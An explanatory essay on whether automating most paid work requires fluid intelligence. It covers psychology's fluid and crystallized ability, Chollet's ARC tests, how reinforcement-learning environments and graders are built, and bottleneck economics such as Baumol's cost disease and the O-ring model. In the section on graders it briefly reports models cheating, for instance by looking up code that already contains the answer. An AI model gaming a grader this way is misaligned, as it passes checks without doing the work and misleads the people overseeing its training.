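# Whether Transformative Economic Automation Requires Fluid Intelligence

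## Fluid intelligence, crystallized skill and the meaning of transformative automation

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that prior learning does not answer. Crystallized skill is learned knowledge and procedures, applied to problems of a known kind. Psychologists introduced the distinction in the 1940s to describe people, and AI researchers later borrowed it to describe machines. The distinction matters for economic forecasts because AI systems have acquired an enormous amount of crystallized skill from their training data, but researchers disagree about how much fluid intelligence they have. If most paid work needs only crystallized skill, machines might take it over without reasoning well about unfamiliar problems. If unfamiliar problems come up often, or come up rarely but hold up other work until they are solved, machines might need fluid intelligence to take over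 most paid work.

### The distinction in people

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability in 1943, and he and John Horn developed them into a full theory in the 1960s. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints the original wording. Cattell described fluid ability as a general capacity to see relations between things, whether new or old, and crystallized ability as "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". He added that these habits first form through fluid ability and later work without it.

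Brown's archival work traces much of this to Donald Hebb, who had tested patients in Montreal after brain surgery. One man, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on tests without language. Hebb remarked that without other tests, the man's high score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, together with his manner and conversation, might easily have been taken as proof that his intellect was intact. Hebb also wrote that it may take intellectual power to produce a better response for the first time, but "not necessarily for its persistence". A good part of the argument about automation depends on this idea that somebody has to solve a problem first, but the people or machines that repeat the solution may not need the ability that found it.

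A test item for fluid intelligence might show a square with a dot in its top left corner, then the same square with the dot at top right, then at bottom right, and ask which of several drawings comes next. Seeing that the dot is moving clockwise takes no schooling, but the test taker has to work out the rule on the spot. *Lost Dynamics and the Dynamics of Loss* describes Cattell's own Culture Fair test, which works this way and has four timed parts of ten to fourteen items each. An item for crystallized intelligence might ask which of five words means the same as "frugal", which test takers can answer at once if they have learned the word but can only guess if they haven't.

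*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that many tasks, both in the laboratory and outside it, need a mixture of fluid and crystallized intelligence. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* explains that the widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll model places both abilities below a general factor, usually called general mental ability, which is what different cognitive tests measure in common. People who do well on tests of one ability tend to do well on tests of the other, so it is hard to tell from good workers' abilities which one their job needs.

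Fluid intelligence and crystallized skill diverge with age. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 American adults on the fifth edition of the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test. The scores below are adjusted for education and scaled so that people aged 25 to 34 average about 100, with a standard deviation of about 15.

| Age | Fluid reasoning | Verbal comprehension (crystallized) |
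|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 101.2 | 100.9 |
| 35–44 | 96.3 | 100.4 |
| 45–54 | 95.0 | 103.7 |
| 65–69 | 89.0 | 103.3 |
| 75–79 | 84.5 | 103.5 |
| 85–90 | 78.1 | 94.1 |

By people's late sixties, fluid reasoning has fallen by about 0.8 of a standard deviation from its peak, while verbal comprehension has barely changed. Winter and colleagues tested people of different ages at one point in time, so part of the gap may come from differences between generations, and adjusting for education removes only one of those differences. Still, the pattern agrees with decades of earlier results. It may bear on automation because many people hold their most senior posts long after fluid reasoning peaks, though job performance need not track either ability.

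### Chollet's definition, and skill that money can buy

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence for machines that has a family resemblance to Cattell's fluid ability. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, restate it, a general intelligence is a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems for which nobody designed or trained it. What counts is the efficiency. Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula comes to something like this:

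intelligence ≈ the average, over a range of tasks, of generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

"Priors" are what was built into the system before training, "experience" is what it went through in training, and "generalization difficulty" is how much the test differs from anything in that training.

Suppose two programs both prepare tax returns with 98 percent accuracy, but the first learned from ten million finished returns and the second from two hundred. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent because it is more sample-efficient, meaning it needed less experience to acquire the skill. Chollet therefore distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence. ARC Prize, the organization that runs his tests, argues that a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill, and that this hides how well the system would cope with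 other tasks.

But Chollet's objection is about how to measure intelligence. A client who wants a tax return filed has no reason to care which of the two programs files it. ARC Prize calls automating the majority of economically valuable work "a useful goal", though it rejects this as a measure of intelligence. So Chollet's argument is not by itself a reason to doubt that skill acquired from training data could automate work. It does suggest that this approach could fail where the data cost more than the work is worth, or where nobody has yet done the task and there are no data to buy.

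To measure the ability directly, Chollet built puzzles that test takers cannot prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it requires no concepts beyond the objects, counting and simple geometry that small children understand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which replaces the grids with small interactive environments and counts the moves players need to solve one the first time they see it, so that people and machines are scored on the same scale. Leading models went from under 1 percent to 70 percent or more on this version during 2026, so the premise that AI lacks fluid intelligence is in dispute.

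*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the fair objection that Chollet's approach may tie intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the tests measure a knack for those puzzles. His definition is also broader than the psychologists' because it covers learning over weeks or months as well as the minute or so of reasoning that a Culture Fair item takes. A system could be good at one and poor at the other.

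### Three degrees of novelty

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "novel" to mean different things. The example of an accountant preparing a small bakery's yearly tax return can show these differences as the task becomes less familiar.

In an ordinary year the accountant has a *new case*, meaning a familiar task with new details. She has never seen these receipts or met this owner, but she has done hundreds of similar returns. She sorts business expenses from private ones, chases two missing invoices and fills in the form, all using methods she already knows.

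The next year the owner rents out the flat above the shop, buys a van and moves to another state in June. The accountant knows the rules for rental income, for vehicles with mixed use and for people who change states, but she has no worked example that combines them. The van carried both bread and floor tiles, before and after the move, so she has to split its costs by purpose and by state, and check that one split does not make the other wrong. This is a *new combination*, in which known parts are joined in an untried way.

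If a customer had paid the bakery for a wedding cake in bitcoin in 2011, its accountant could not have been sure whether to treat the payment as foreign money, a commodity or barter, and so which rules to combine. The American tax authority published guidance on taxing bitcoin only in 2014, when it chose to treat it as property. In 2011 this was a *new kind of problem*, one whose parts or rules are themselves unknown. A sceptic might answer that the barter rules were familiar enough and that this was one more combination of known rules. The boundary between new combinations and new kinds of problem is blurry, and where we draw it greatly affects how much fluid intelligence work appears to need.

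Novelty is different from difficulty. A multinational's accounts can be very hard but routine for a specialist, and Chollet's puzzles are easy for most people even though they are new to everyone. Novelty also depends on what the solver has seen before. The bakery's van may be a new combination for this accountant but familiar to an AI system trained on millions of returns. For a machine, the relevant measure is training coverage, the share of the tasks it is given in use that resemble something in its training. Coverage also grows over time. Once the tax authority had ruled on bitcoin and accountants had written up their methods, the next cake paid for in bitcoin was merely a new case, much as one would expect from Hebb's remark.

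### Two thresholds for "transformative"

Forecasters use "transformative" for at least two outcomes. The first is that machines do most of the tasks people are paid to do today. Because this list of tasks is fixed, the threshold can be met even if people move into new occupations, just as machines took over most of the farm work of 1850 without ending employment. "Most" is ambiguous, because filing an invoice and removing a tumour each count as one task, so counting tasks can give a different answer from counting hours or wages.

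The second threshold is an acceleration in economic growth comparable to that of the industrial revolution, though economists have no agreed cut-off. World output grew by well under 1 percent a year for most of history before 1800 and has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. A similar proportional increase would bring growth to something like 20 or 30 percent a year, and at 30 percent output doubles in under three years.

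The first threshold does not guarantee the second. Even if machines did most tasks, the remaining ones could be a bottleneck that limits total output, because more of everything else cannot replace them. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek on a possibility beyond both thresholds, that labour itself might become optional. For that reason, he thinks success in building artificial general intelligence would not bring "another Industrial Revolution" of the kind that ended by rewarding workers.

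### What "requires" can mean

The claim that automation requires fluid intelligence combines three different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The simplest version of the claim is that today's tasks require fluid intelligence. For example, an accountant, whether human or machine, must be able to handle problems that training did not cover. One could test this claim by examining how often such problems arise in the work and how much depends on solving them.

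A different claim is that *building* automated systems requires fluid intelligence. This is very likely true, but people can supply that intelligence, so the systems themselves may not need it. The power loom has no fluid intelligence, but its inventors had enough to automate weaving. With AI, people can likewise collect the right examples and devise verifiable feedback, a signal such as a passed test that tells the system whether its answer was right. Chollet and colleagues point out that this work is expensive and specialized, and that the reach of automation currently depends on how much of it society will pay for. Machines would need fluid intelligence if they had to do this work themselves, but the claim doesn't imply that they must. For example, filing tax returns might take no fluid intelligence even if human engineers need a great deal of it to build a machine that files them.

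The last claim concerns keeping pace as work changes. Tawil cites research finding that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. A system that had mastered every task done today might still fall behind as new tasks appeared, unless somebody kept retraining it or it could learn them itself. This matters most for the second threshold, because the kinds of work would presumably change much faster in an economy that doubles every few years than they do now.

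### The two main positions

One camp expects broad learned skill to be enough, at least for office work. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest version of this view in 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Bricken argued that if AI progress stalled and the models had no general intelligence, white-collar tasks should still be automated within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". The reasoning is that collecting data on office tasks costs little compared with the salaries paid for doing them. Douglas thought existing algorithms were sufficient given enough data of the right kinds, though he did not expect progress to stall, and he expected robots to lag behind. The start-up Mechanize has built its business on this idea, making simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. In its launch statement, quoted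 by the blogger thezvi in *You Better Mechanize*, the company puts wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and predicts explosive growth from automating labour completely. Many others who forecast rapid automation, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, base their forecasts on models becoming more capable in general, so they do not need the stronger claim that skill alone would be enough.

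The other camp thinks that the unfamiliar and unrecorded part of work will hold back the rest. Chollet and colleagues accept that machines can reliably automate a field where training covers the knowledge and feedback is verifiable, with no new science. They wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" but remained tied to what the models knew, and that such fields were still a fairly narrow part of the whole. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Tawil's account, expect change to take decades, and Tawil lists brittleness and edge cases among the reasons their camp gives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". And the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered Bricken and Douglas directly in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025):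 if progress stopped with the models of June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go. (Patel and Douglas are both investors in Mechanize, so the disagreement has not kept them from backing the same bet.)

Patel's doubts are about learning on the job more than solving novel problems. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips, tasks well within their training, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors improved with practice, while the models lost whatever they had picked up about his taste when a session ended. Patel wrote that people are useful mainly because they can build up context and learn from their own failures, and less because of their "raw intelligence". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also doubted that mass automation was possible without further progress, replied that many people would count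 speed of learning on the job as one aspect of intelligence. Chollet's definition includes it, but Culture Fair items do not test it. A firm could therefore fail to automate a job that never involves new kinds of problems, because the system would need the same instructions again in each session.

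## How broad training could automate work without adapting to novelty

In the interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Bricken and Douglas expected AI to automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress stalled in 2025. Their reasoning is mostly about cost. An accountant who has learned to prepare tax returns can serve perhaps a few hundred clients, but a model with the same skill can run in as many copies as there are paying customers. Patel remarked in the same interview that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over all those copies, so a training method that would be far too expensive for one person may be cheap for a model. This matters because, as Douglas conceded, there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do.

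Douglas's evidence that enough data would work came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. He said this had already produced expert-level performance where the model had a good feedback loop, though researchers had shown it conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Extending the result to ordinary office work requires turning that work into set problems with automatic scores, like those in a programming contest, and a small industry now does this.

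### How developers train a model for a job

Suppose a developer wants a model that prepares tax returns for small businesses like the bakery. The developer first needs to choose tasks, and the useful ones are those that current models get wrong. Mechanize, which sells such tasks to AI companies, compares each one to a take-home test for a job applicant. One engineer usually spends about a week on each task. New engineers tend to propose tasks that are too easy, so the company advises them to take their first idea and make it ten times harder. The bakery's ordinary return would probably be too easy, and its return for the year with the van and the move to another state would be a better choice.

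Next, the developer records experts at work. In this example, the recordings might show accountants sorting receipts and chasing invoices. *How to fully automate software engineering*, by Mechanize's founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), explains that a model that fails every time never earns a reward, so it needs some human examples before it can learn from practice. Douglas imagined what developers could do if they were able to "pre-train on every screen in America". In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their clicks, keystrokes and screens, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). A staff petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and accounts differ on whether the recordings were ever used to train a model.

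The developer then builds a practice environment, a simulated workplace with a grader. For tax returns, it might contain a copy of accounting software, an inbox of receipts and a client who answers questions. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe working copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal. Developers can also combine several copies. In an example from SemiAnalysis, a simulated colleague asks for a change over Slack halfway through a programming task.

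Most of the effort in building a training environment goes into the grader. Mechanize combines fixed tests with a written rubric that another AI model applies. Fixed tests are reliable, but they only work if the instructions spell out exactly what to produce. An AI grader can judge work that is less tightly specified, but its scores vary from one run to the next. Graders can also give good work a low score. In one of Mechanize's examples, a model scored zero because it saved its finished code to its own copy of a project and the grader checked only the original. Bad work can score well too. A tax grader that checked only the final amount owed would give full marks to a return in which two errors cancelled out. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the answer, and Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to cheating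 as the mark of a good environment.

In training, the model might attempt the same return 64 times. The training method compares the attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent to start with, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached around 70 percent. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a modest-scale example in which training raised an open model's score from 11 to 39 percent on a standard set of real software repairs. The trained model scored 35 and 31 percent on two newer sets. The newer repairs were new cases of a kind of task the model had practised, and the argument for crystallized skill requires only that the model can handle such cases.

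Finally, the developer releases the model, collects its failures from customers, and turns them into new practice tasks. Some failures only show up this way. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* describes a test that gave models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models mostly checked that games started and never played them, so their programs tended to start games but break during play. Erdil explained that the obvious faults in such software are quick to fix, but others appear once in a million or a billion frames, and even human developers find those only through bug reports and then patch them one at a time.

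People supply the fluid intelligence in this loop. An engineer has to work out why the model fails and design a grader that it can't fool, though Mechanize already uses AI for part of this. The loop also improves a single model that all customers share, so it doesn't teach the model how a particular firm likes things done. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, considers this gap decisive.

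### ARC Prize's two conditions

ARC Prize accepts much of this argument. In its December 2025 review of the year's results, it called domains "reliably automatable" if they have both knowledge coverage and verifiable feedback (ARC Prize, 2025). In the tax example, the recordings help with knowledge coverage, and the grader provides verifiable feedback.

Feedback also helps after training, because a program can have the model propose an answer, check it and try again. One such program, made by Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version of the ARC puzzles from 31 to 54 percent, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

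ARC Prize thought that for many automatable problems, and perhaps most, meeting the two conditions cost more than society would currently pay, though it expected better engineering to bring the cost down. Its disagreement with Bricken and Douglas is therefore partly about cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a practice task, though the most complex software tasks could cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a product like Slack would cost around $300,000.

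Computing power adds to this. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, projected the cost of training on one task from the length of each attempt, the price of a token (a word or piece of a word), the number of attempts and the number of times developers reuse the task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400

They concluded that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task, because a cheap, badly made task would waste the computing power used on it.

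### How much work the common tasks cover

Whether such prices are high depends on how many kinds of task there are and how often each comes up. As an illustration, suppose office work consists of a million kinds of task, and that each kind's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common kind then comes up half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. Words in a language follow roughly this pattern, though office tasks may not. If developers train a model on the *k* most common of *N* kinds, the share of occurrences they cover is

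coverage ≈ (ln *k* + 0.58) ÷ (ln *N* + 0.58)

If there are a million kinds, training on the 10,000 most common covers 68 percent of occurrences, and training on the 100,000 most common covers 84 percent. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 16 percentage points, so covering the last 16 percent requires training on another 900,000 kinds.

Even so, Bricken and Douglas may be right that salaries justify training on every single task. Suppose each kind of task takes 100 practice tasks, each requiring $2,000 to build and $2,400 in computing power. That comes to $440,000 for each kind, or $44 billion for the top 100,000. Suppose also that all this office work pays $10 trillion a year, a little over half of the American wage bill that Mechanize cites, and that wages for each kind are proportional to how often it occurs. Then even the rarest of the million kinds accounts for about $700,000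 in wages a year, and training for it would pay for itself within a year if the developer could collect most of the savings.

Finding enough people might be harder than finding the money. If each practice task took a week of skilled work, covering the top 100,000 kinds of task would take around 200,000 person-years. Barber and Denain's interviewees already said the main bottleneck was keeping up quality while expanding.

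The result also depends heavily on the shape of the tail, meaning how much of the work consists of rare tasks:

| Assumption | Top 10,000 kinds cover | Top 100,000 kinds cover |
|---|---|---|
| A million kinds, thinner tail (1/rank^1.2) | 91% | 97% |
| A million kinds, 1/rank | 68% | 84% |
| A million kinds, fatter tail (1/rank^0.8) | 36% | 61% |
| A hundred million kinds, 1/rank | 52% | 64% |

The last row fits Bricken and Douglas's argument least well. With 100 million kinds of task and the same costs and wages, training pays for itself within a year only for the 1.2 million most common kinds, which cover about 77 percent of occurrences. The remaining 23 percent is spread across nearly 99 million kinds, each too rare for training to pay for itself in that time. Under ARC Prize's cost cutoff, people would then still do a large share of the work, even though a developer could automate any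 one of these rare tasks by paying enough.

A job may well involve more kinds of task than its description suggests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports results from a practice environment for scheduling meetings, built by the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the instructions named the exact calendar, and about 40 percent of the time when the same tasks described it in ordinary language. An office manager would call both versions the same kind of task, but an agent trained only on the explicit version would have practiced only the easier one.

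Transfer between kinds would instead raise coverage. If practice on the top 10,000 kinds also enabled the model to handle half of everything else, coverage would rise from 68 to 84 percent, the same gain as from ten times as much training. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, acknowledged that reinforcement learning at the time generalized poorly beyond the situations a model had practised. They expected this to change once developers trained models on thousands of varied environments containing work that would take people roughly 10,000 years in total. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, had practised on about six years' worth.

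Their hope is based on an analogy with GPT-3, which learned many skills from general text without separate training for each. Almost a year later, Reed (2026) wrote in *The Goodhart Singularity* that he had still seen no compelling evidence of reinforcement learning doing anything similar. The more the forecast depends on transfer, especially to untried combinations of tasks, the less it rests on crystallized skill alone.

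### Work that is hard to grade, record or explain

Software is close to the best case for this method. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a Berkeley thesis, points out that actions in software take few resources and have immediate consequences, and that programmers have already built the tools to check them. Yet even in software, automatic graders miss a lot. Erdil and colleagues note that it is easy to see whether code passes a thorough set of tests, but much harder to judge whether it will be easy to maintain, or whether the agent understood a customer who wasn't sure what they wanted. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a standard benchmark.

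Douglas responded that longer tasks can be easier to judge. It may be hard to say whether an email to a client is tactful, but it's easy to see whether the client renews the contract. If models can reach such outcomes, developers don't need to grade each step. But the feedback arrives late and contains little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares this with learning from text, where a model gets something to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens for a single score. Some outcomes also take a fixed time to arrive, however much a developer spends. Douglas gave the example of biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Similarly, an error in a tax return can go unnoticed for years until somebody audits it.

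Missing data is a separate problem. Reed argues that for most jobs the available text consists of descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the work, and he compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Recording experts could fill much of that gap, at least for work on a computer. But Reed thinks some of the data don't exist yet, because nobody knows how customers will respond to a product until they see it, and a simulation can't reveal preferences that its designers don't know. Reed is arguing against the idea that AI research inside a data centre would quickly produce superintelligence. He expects wide use of AI in the economy to supply the missing data, so his objection is mostly a reason to think the loop of release and retraining would be slow, rather than that it would fail.

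Douglas also blamed missing data for the slow progress of robots, which many researchers explain by Moravec's paradox: machines find many things easy that are hard for people, and the reverse. On the usual account, evolution spent far longer on perfecting movement and perception than on mathematics. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned the paradox into a forecast of which jobs AI can automate. Three AI models scored some 19,000 tasks from an American government database of occupations, using four factors:

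exposure = (performance variance + data abundance + tacit knowledge + algorithmic gap) ÷ 4

Each factor runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate. Performance variance is how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task. Schaal takes high variance as a sign that evolution has not perfected the task. The algorithmic gap reflects how much the task draws on things the human brain does especially efficiently, such as handling objects. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have trouble putting into words. It makes automation harder, so a score of 2 means the task needs very little of it.

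In the index, management, science and technical jobs are the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. That fits the expectation that office work will be automated first. But the index has no factor for verifiable feedback, so management can rank near the top even though good management is very hard to grade. The index also lets abundant data offset a job's reliance on tacit knowledge, and Schaal found that the tacit knowledge scores were negatively correlated with the other three. So tasks that look easy to automate on other grounds tend to take years of experience. Better-paid workers also have more tacit knowledge, so the salaries that would pay for this training are highest where more of the skill is unwritten.

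A model may not need a skill to be put into words, because it learns from examples, and recordings of an experienced auditor might contain patterns that the auditor couldn't explain. This seems right for skills that are visible on screen, but not for those that depend on, say, a conversation in the corridor. Schaal cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers suggest that tacit knowledge might protect senior staff.

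The index deserves some caution. The AI models judged each task from a short written description, and one of them returned usable scores for only about 60 percent of tasks and tended to rate any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed. Schaal's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, but both indexes consist of ratings rather than records of tasks that AI has taken over.

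Later events can't cleanly settle the original forecast either. Bricken and Douglas made it for a world in which progress stalled, but progress continued, so if AI automates most office work by 2030, greater general ability might be the reason. Failures by newer models are more informative because those models have both more practice and more capability. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

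Even Mechanize's founders, whose business depends on this kind of training, forecast slower automation than Bricken and Douglas do. Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by about 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. Besiroglu also said that the date depends on whether "everything" means everything or just most things. This ambiguity probably explains some of the gap between 2030 and 2045, since a model trained on the common tasks first will be able to do most of the work long before it can do all of it.

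## How much a small share of unautomated work can hold back output

Forecasts of automation depend heavily on how much the remaining unautomated work limits output. Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each tax return, nine on familiar steps and one on a question that no machine can answer. If a machine takes over the familiar steps at no cost, the accountant can finish ten returns in the time that one used to take. A faster machine would not raise output further, because every return still needs an hour of human work.

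Now suppose a firm does this work with nine clerks who handle the familiar steps and one specialist who answers the hard questions. If the machine replaces all nine clerks and they can't learn the specialist's job, the firm finishes no more returns than before.

### Baumol's cost disease and the O-ring

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slower productivity growth take up more of it. When farming becomes more productive, food gets cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra food to make up for the lower price. They spend more of their income on things like nursing and teaching, where an hour of work achieves about as much as it did before. Hospitals and schools also have to match the wages their staff could earn elsewhere, so their prices rise. Economists call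 this Baumol's cost disease. It slows growth in the whole economy because a growing share of spending goes to the work that improves least, which Aghion, Jones and Jones describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* as "essential and yet hard to improve".

Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, applied this to AI with an imaginary economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still need buildings and more think-pieces can't replace them.

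Michael Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, is about quality instead of quantity. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a product depends on every task going well:

value = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here each *q* is the chance that one task goes right. If a product takes ten tasks and each goes right 90 percent of the time, 35 percent of the products are sound. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly and people still do the tenth at 90 percent, 90 percent of the products are sound. Better machines can't raise that share further. Skill at the tenth task also becomes more valuable. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent yields about 3 more sound products per hundred before automation and 9 more afterwards.

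The O-ring model matters for unfamiliar problems because a machine might do nine tasks correctly and get the tenth wrong without anybody noticing. For example, a tax return with nine correct schedules is still wrong if it lists the wrong state of residence.

### The bottleneck formula

Aghion and colleagues combined Baumol's idea with automation by treating the economy's output as a mixture of many tasks. With *x* for the amount of each task that gets done, and all tasks equally important, the mixture is

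output = (average of *x*^((*s*−1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s*−1))

The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *s* is close to 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like the ten hours in the tax return, and output equals the amount of the scarcest task. When *s* is higher but still below 1, every task is essential, but more of one partly makes up for less of another. When *s* is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited.

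Suppose that workers start out spread evenly over all tasks, so that every *x* is 1 and output is 1. Machines then take over a share *b* of the tasks and supply them without limit. Since *s* is below 1, the exponent (*s*−1)/*s* is negative, so the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero and those tasks no longer limit anything. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where *x* rises from 1 to 1/(1−*b*). Output therefore multiplies by

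(1−*b*)^(1/(*s*−1))

If the displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks, *x* stays at 1 there and output rises by a factor of only (1−*b*)^(*s*/(*s*−1)). The table shows both cases.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers | *s* near 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | move | 2× | 2.7× | 4× |
| 50% | cannot move | no gain | 1.3× | 2× |
| 90% | move | 10× | 27× | 100× |
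| 90% | cannot move | no gain | 2.7× | 10× |
| 99% | move | 100× | 720× | 10,000× |
| 99% | cannot move | no gain | 7.2× | 100× |

A bottleneck can rule out unbounded growth and still allow a transformation. If 90 percent automation arrived over twenty years and workers moved to the remaining tasks, a tenfold rise in output would mean average growth of about 12 percent a year, and a hundredfold rise about 26 percent. The faster rate would count as an acceleration on the scale of the industrial revolution, at least until the gains ran out. Coey (2025) makes a similar point about cost disease, arguing that slow overall growth is compatible with radical change across broad sectors and much higher living standards.

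The table also supports the worry about the work left unautomated. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies output by the same factor as going from 0 to 90 percent. People who expect AI to stop at 90 percent are therefore making a very different forecast from those who expect it to reach 99, even though both groups expect AI to do nearly everything.

Aghion and colleagues also show that such an economy could look ordinary as automation proceeds. In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero.

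### What the formula assumes

The hundredfold figure holds only if the supply of machines is unlimited. If *s* is 0.5 and machines supply only ten times the original amount of each automated task, output rises tenfold. If they supply a hundred times as much, it rises 53-fold. Aghion and colleagues add that automating a task raises output only if more machine capacity than labor is available per task. A country short of chips or electricity might therefore gain little from automating another task.

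The formula also assumes that displaced workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. If they are half as productive, the gains from 90 percent automation fall from 10× and 100× to 5.5× and 55×. The gap could be much larger if the remaining tasks are unfamiliar problems that only a few people can solve. And when unfamiliar problems are scattered through a job, someone who has to stay on hand for them isn't free to work elsewhere.

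Output also depends on demand. An accountant who can finish ten times as many returns needs ten times as many clients to do so. In a whole economy, people can spend the money they save on other things, but those things may take more human work to produce than what they bought before. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out new kinds of work.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the reason machines can't do the remaining tasks. The tasks might require fluid intelligence, but they might equally require hands or a licence, or customers might insist on a human being.

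### What past automation suggests

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how strongly scarce essential tasks, which they call weak links, have held back the American economy. They set *s* at 0.3, based mainly on research into how easily firms substitute capital for labor. Most estimates in that research fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because part of the measured substitution comes from automating more tasks. They also cite evidence from computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their income on it.

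Their history of automation since 1950 suggests that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the average worker did. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labor and capital explain). Even as machines improved at the tasks already automated, the tasks people still did would soon have limited growth.

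The accuracy of these estimates depends on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. The answers give an automated share of 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation went at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1.

For the future, they first ask what would happen if machines did one group of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

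- Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, and automating it completely would raise output by less than 1 percent.
- Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third, and automating all of it would raise output by a little under 20 percent.

The second result is surprisingly small, largely because displaced office workers remain idle in this calculation. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. With *s* at 0.75, output would more than triple even if nobody moved.

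Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which people always do 5 percent of tasks. Their examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Most of these need a body or a personal relationship at least as much as they need reasoning about new problems. People already do only about 19 percent of tasks on this measure, so getting to 5 percent is a smaller step than it sounds. With the 2023 figures, output in their model rises about 8.5 times if workers move freely. Growth then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they put at 0.5 percent a year.

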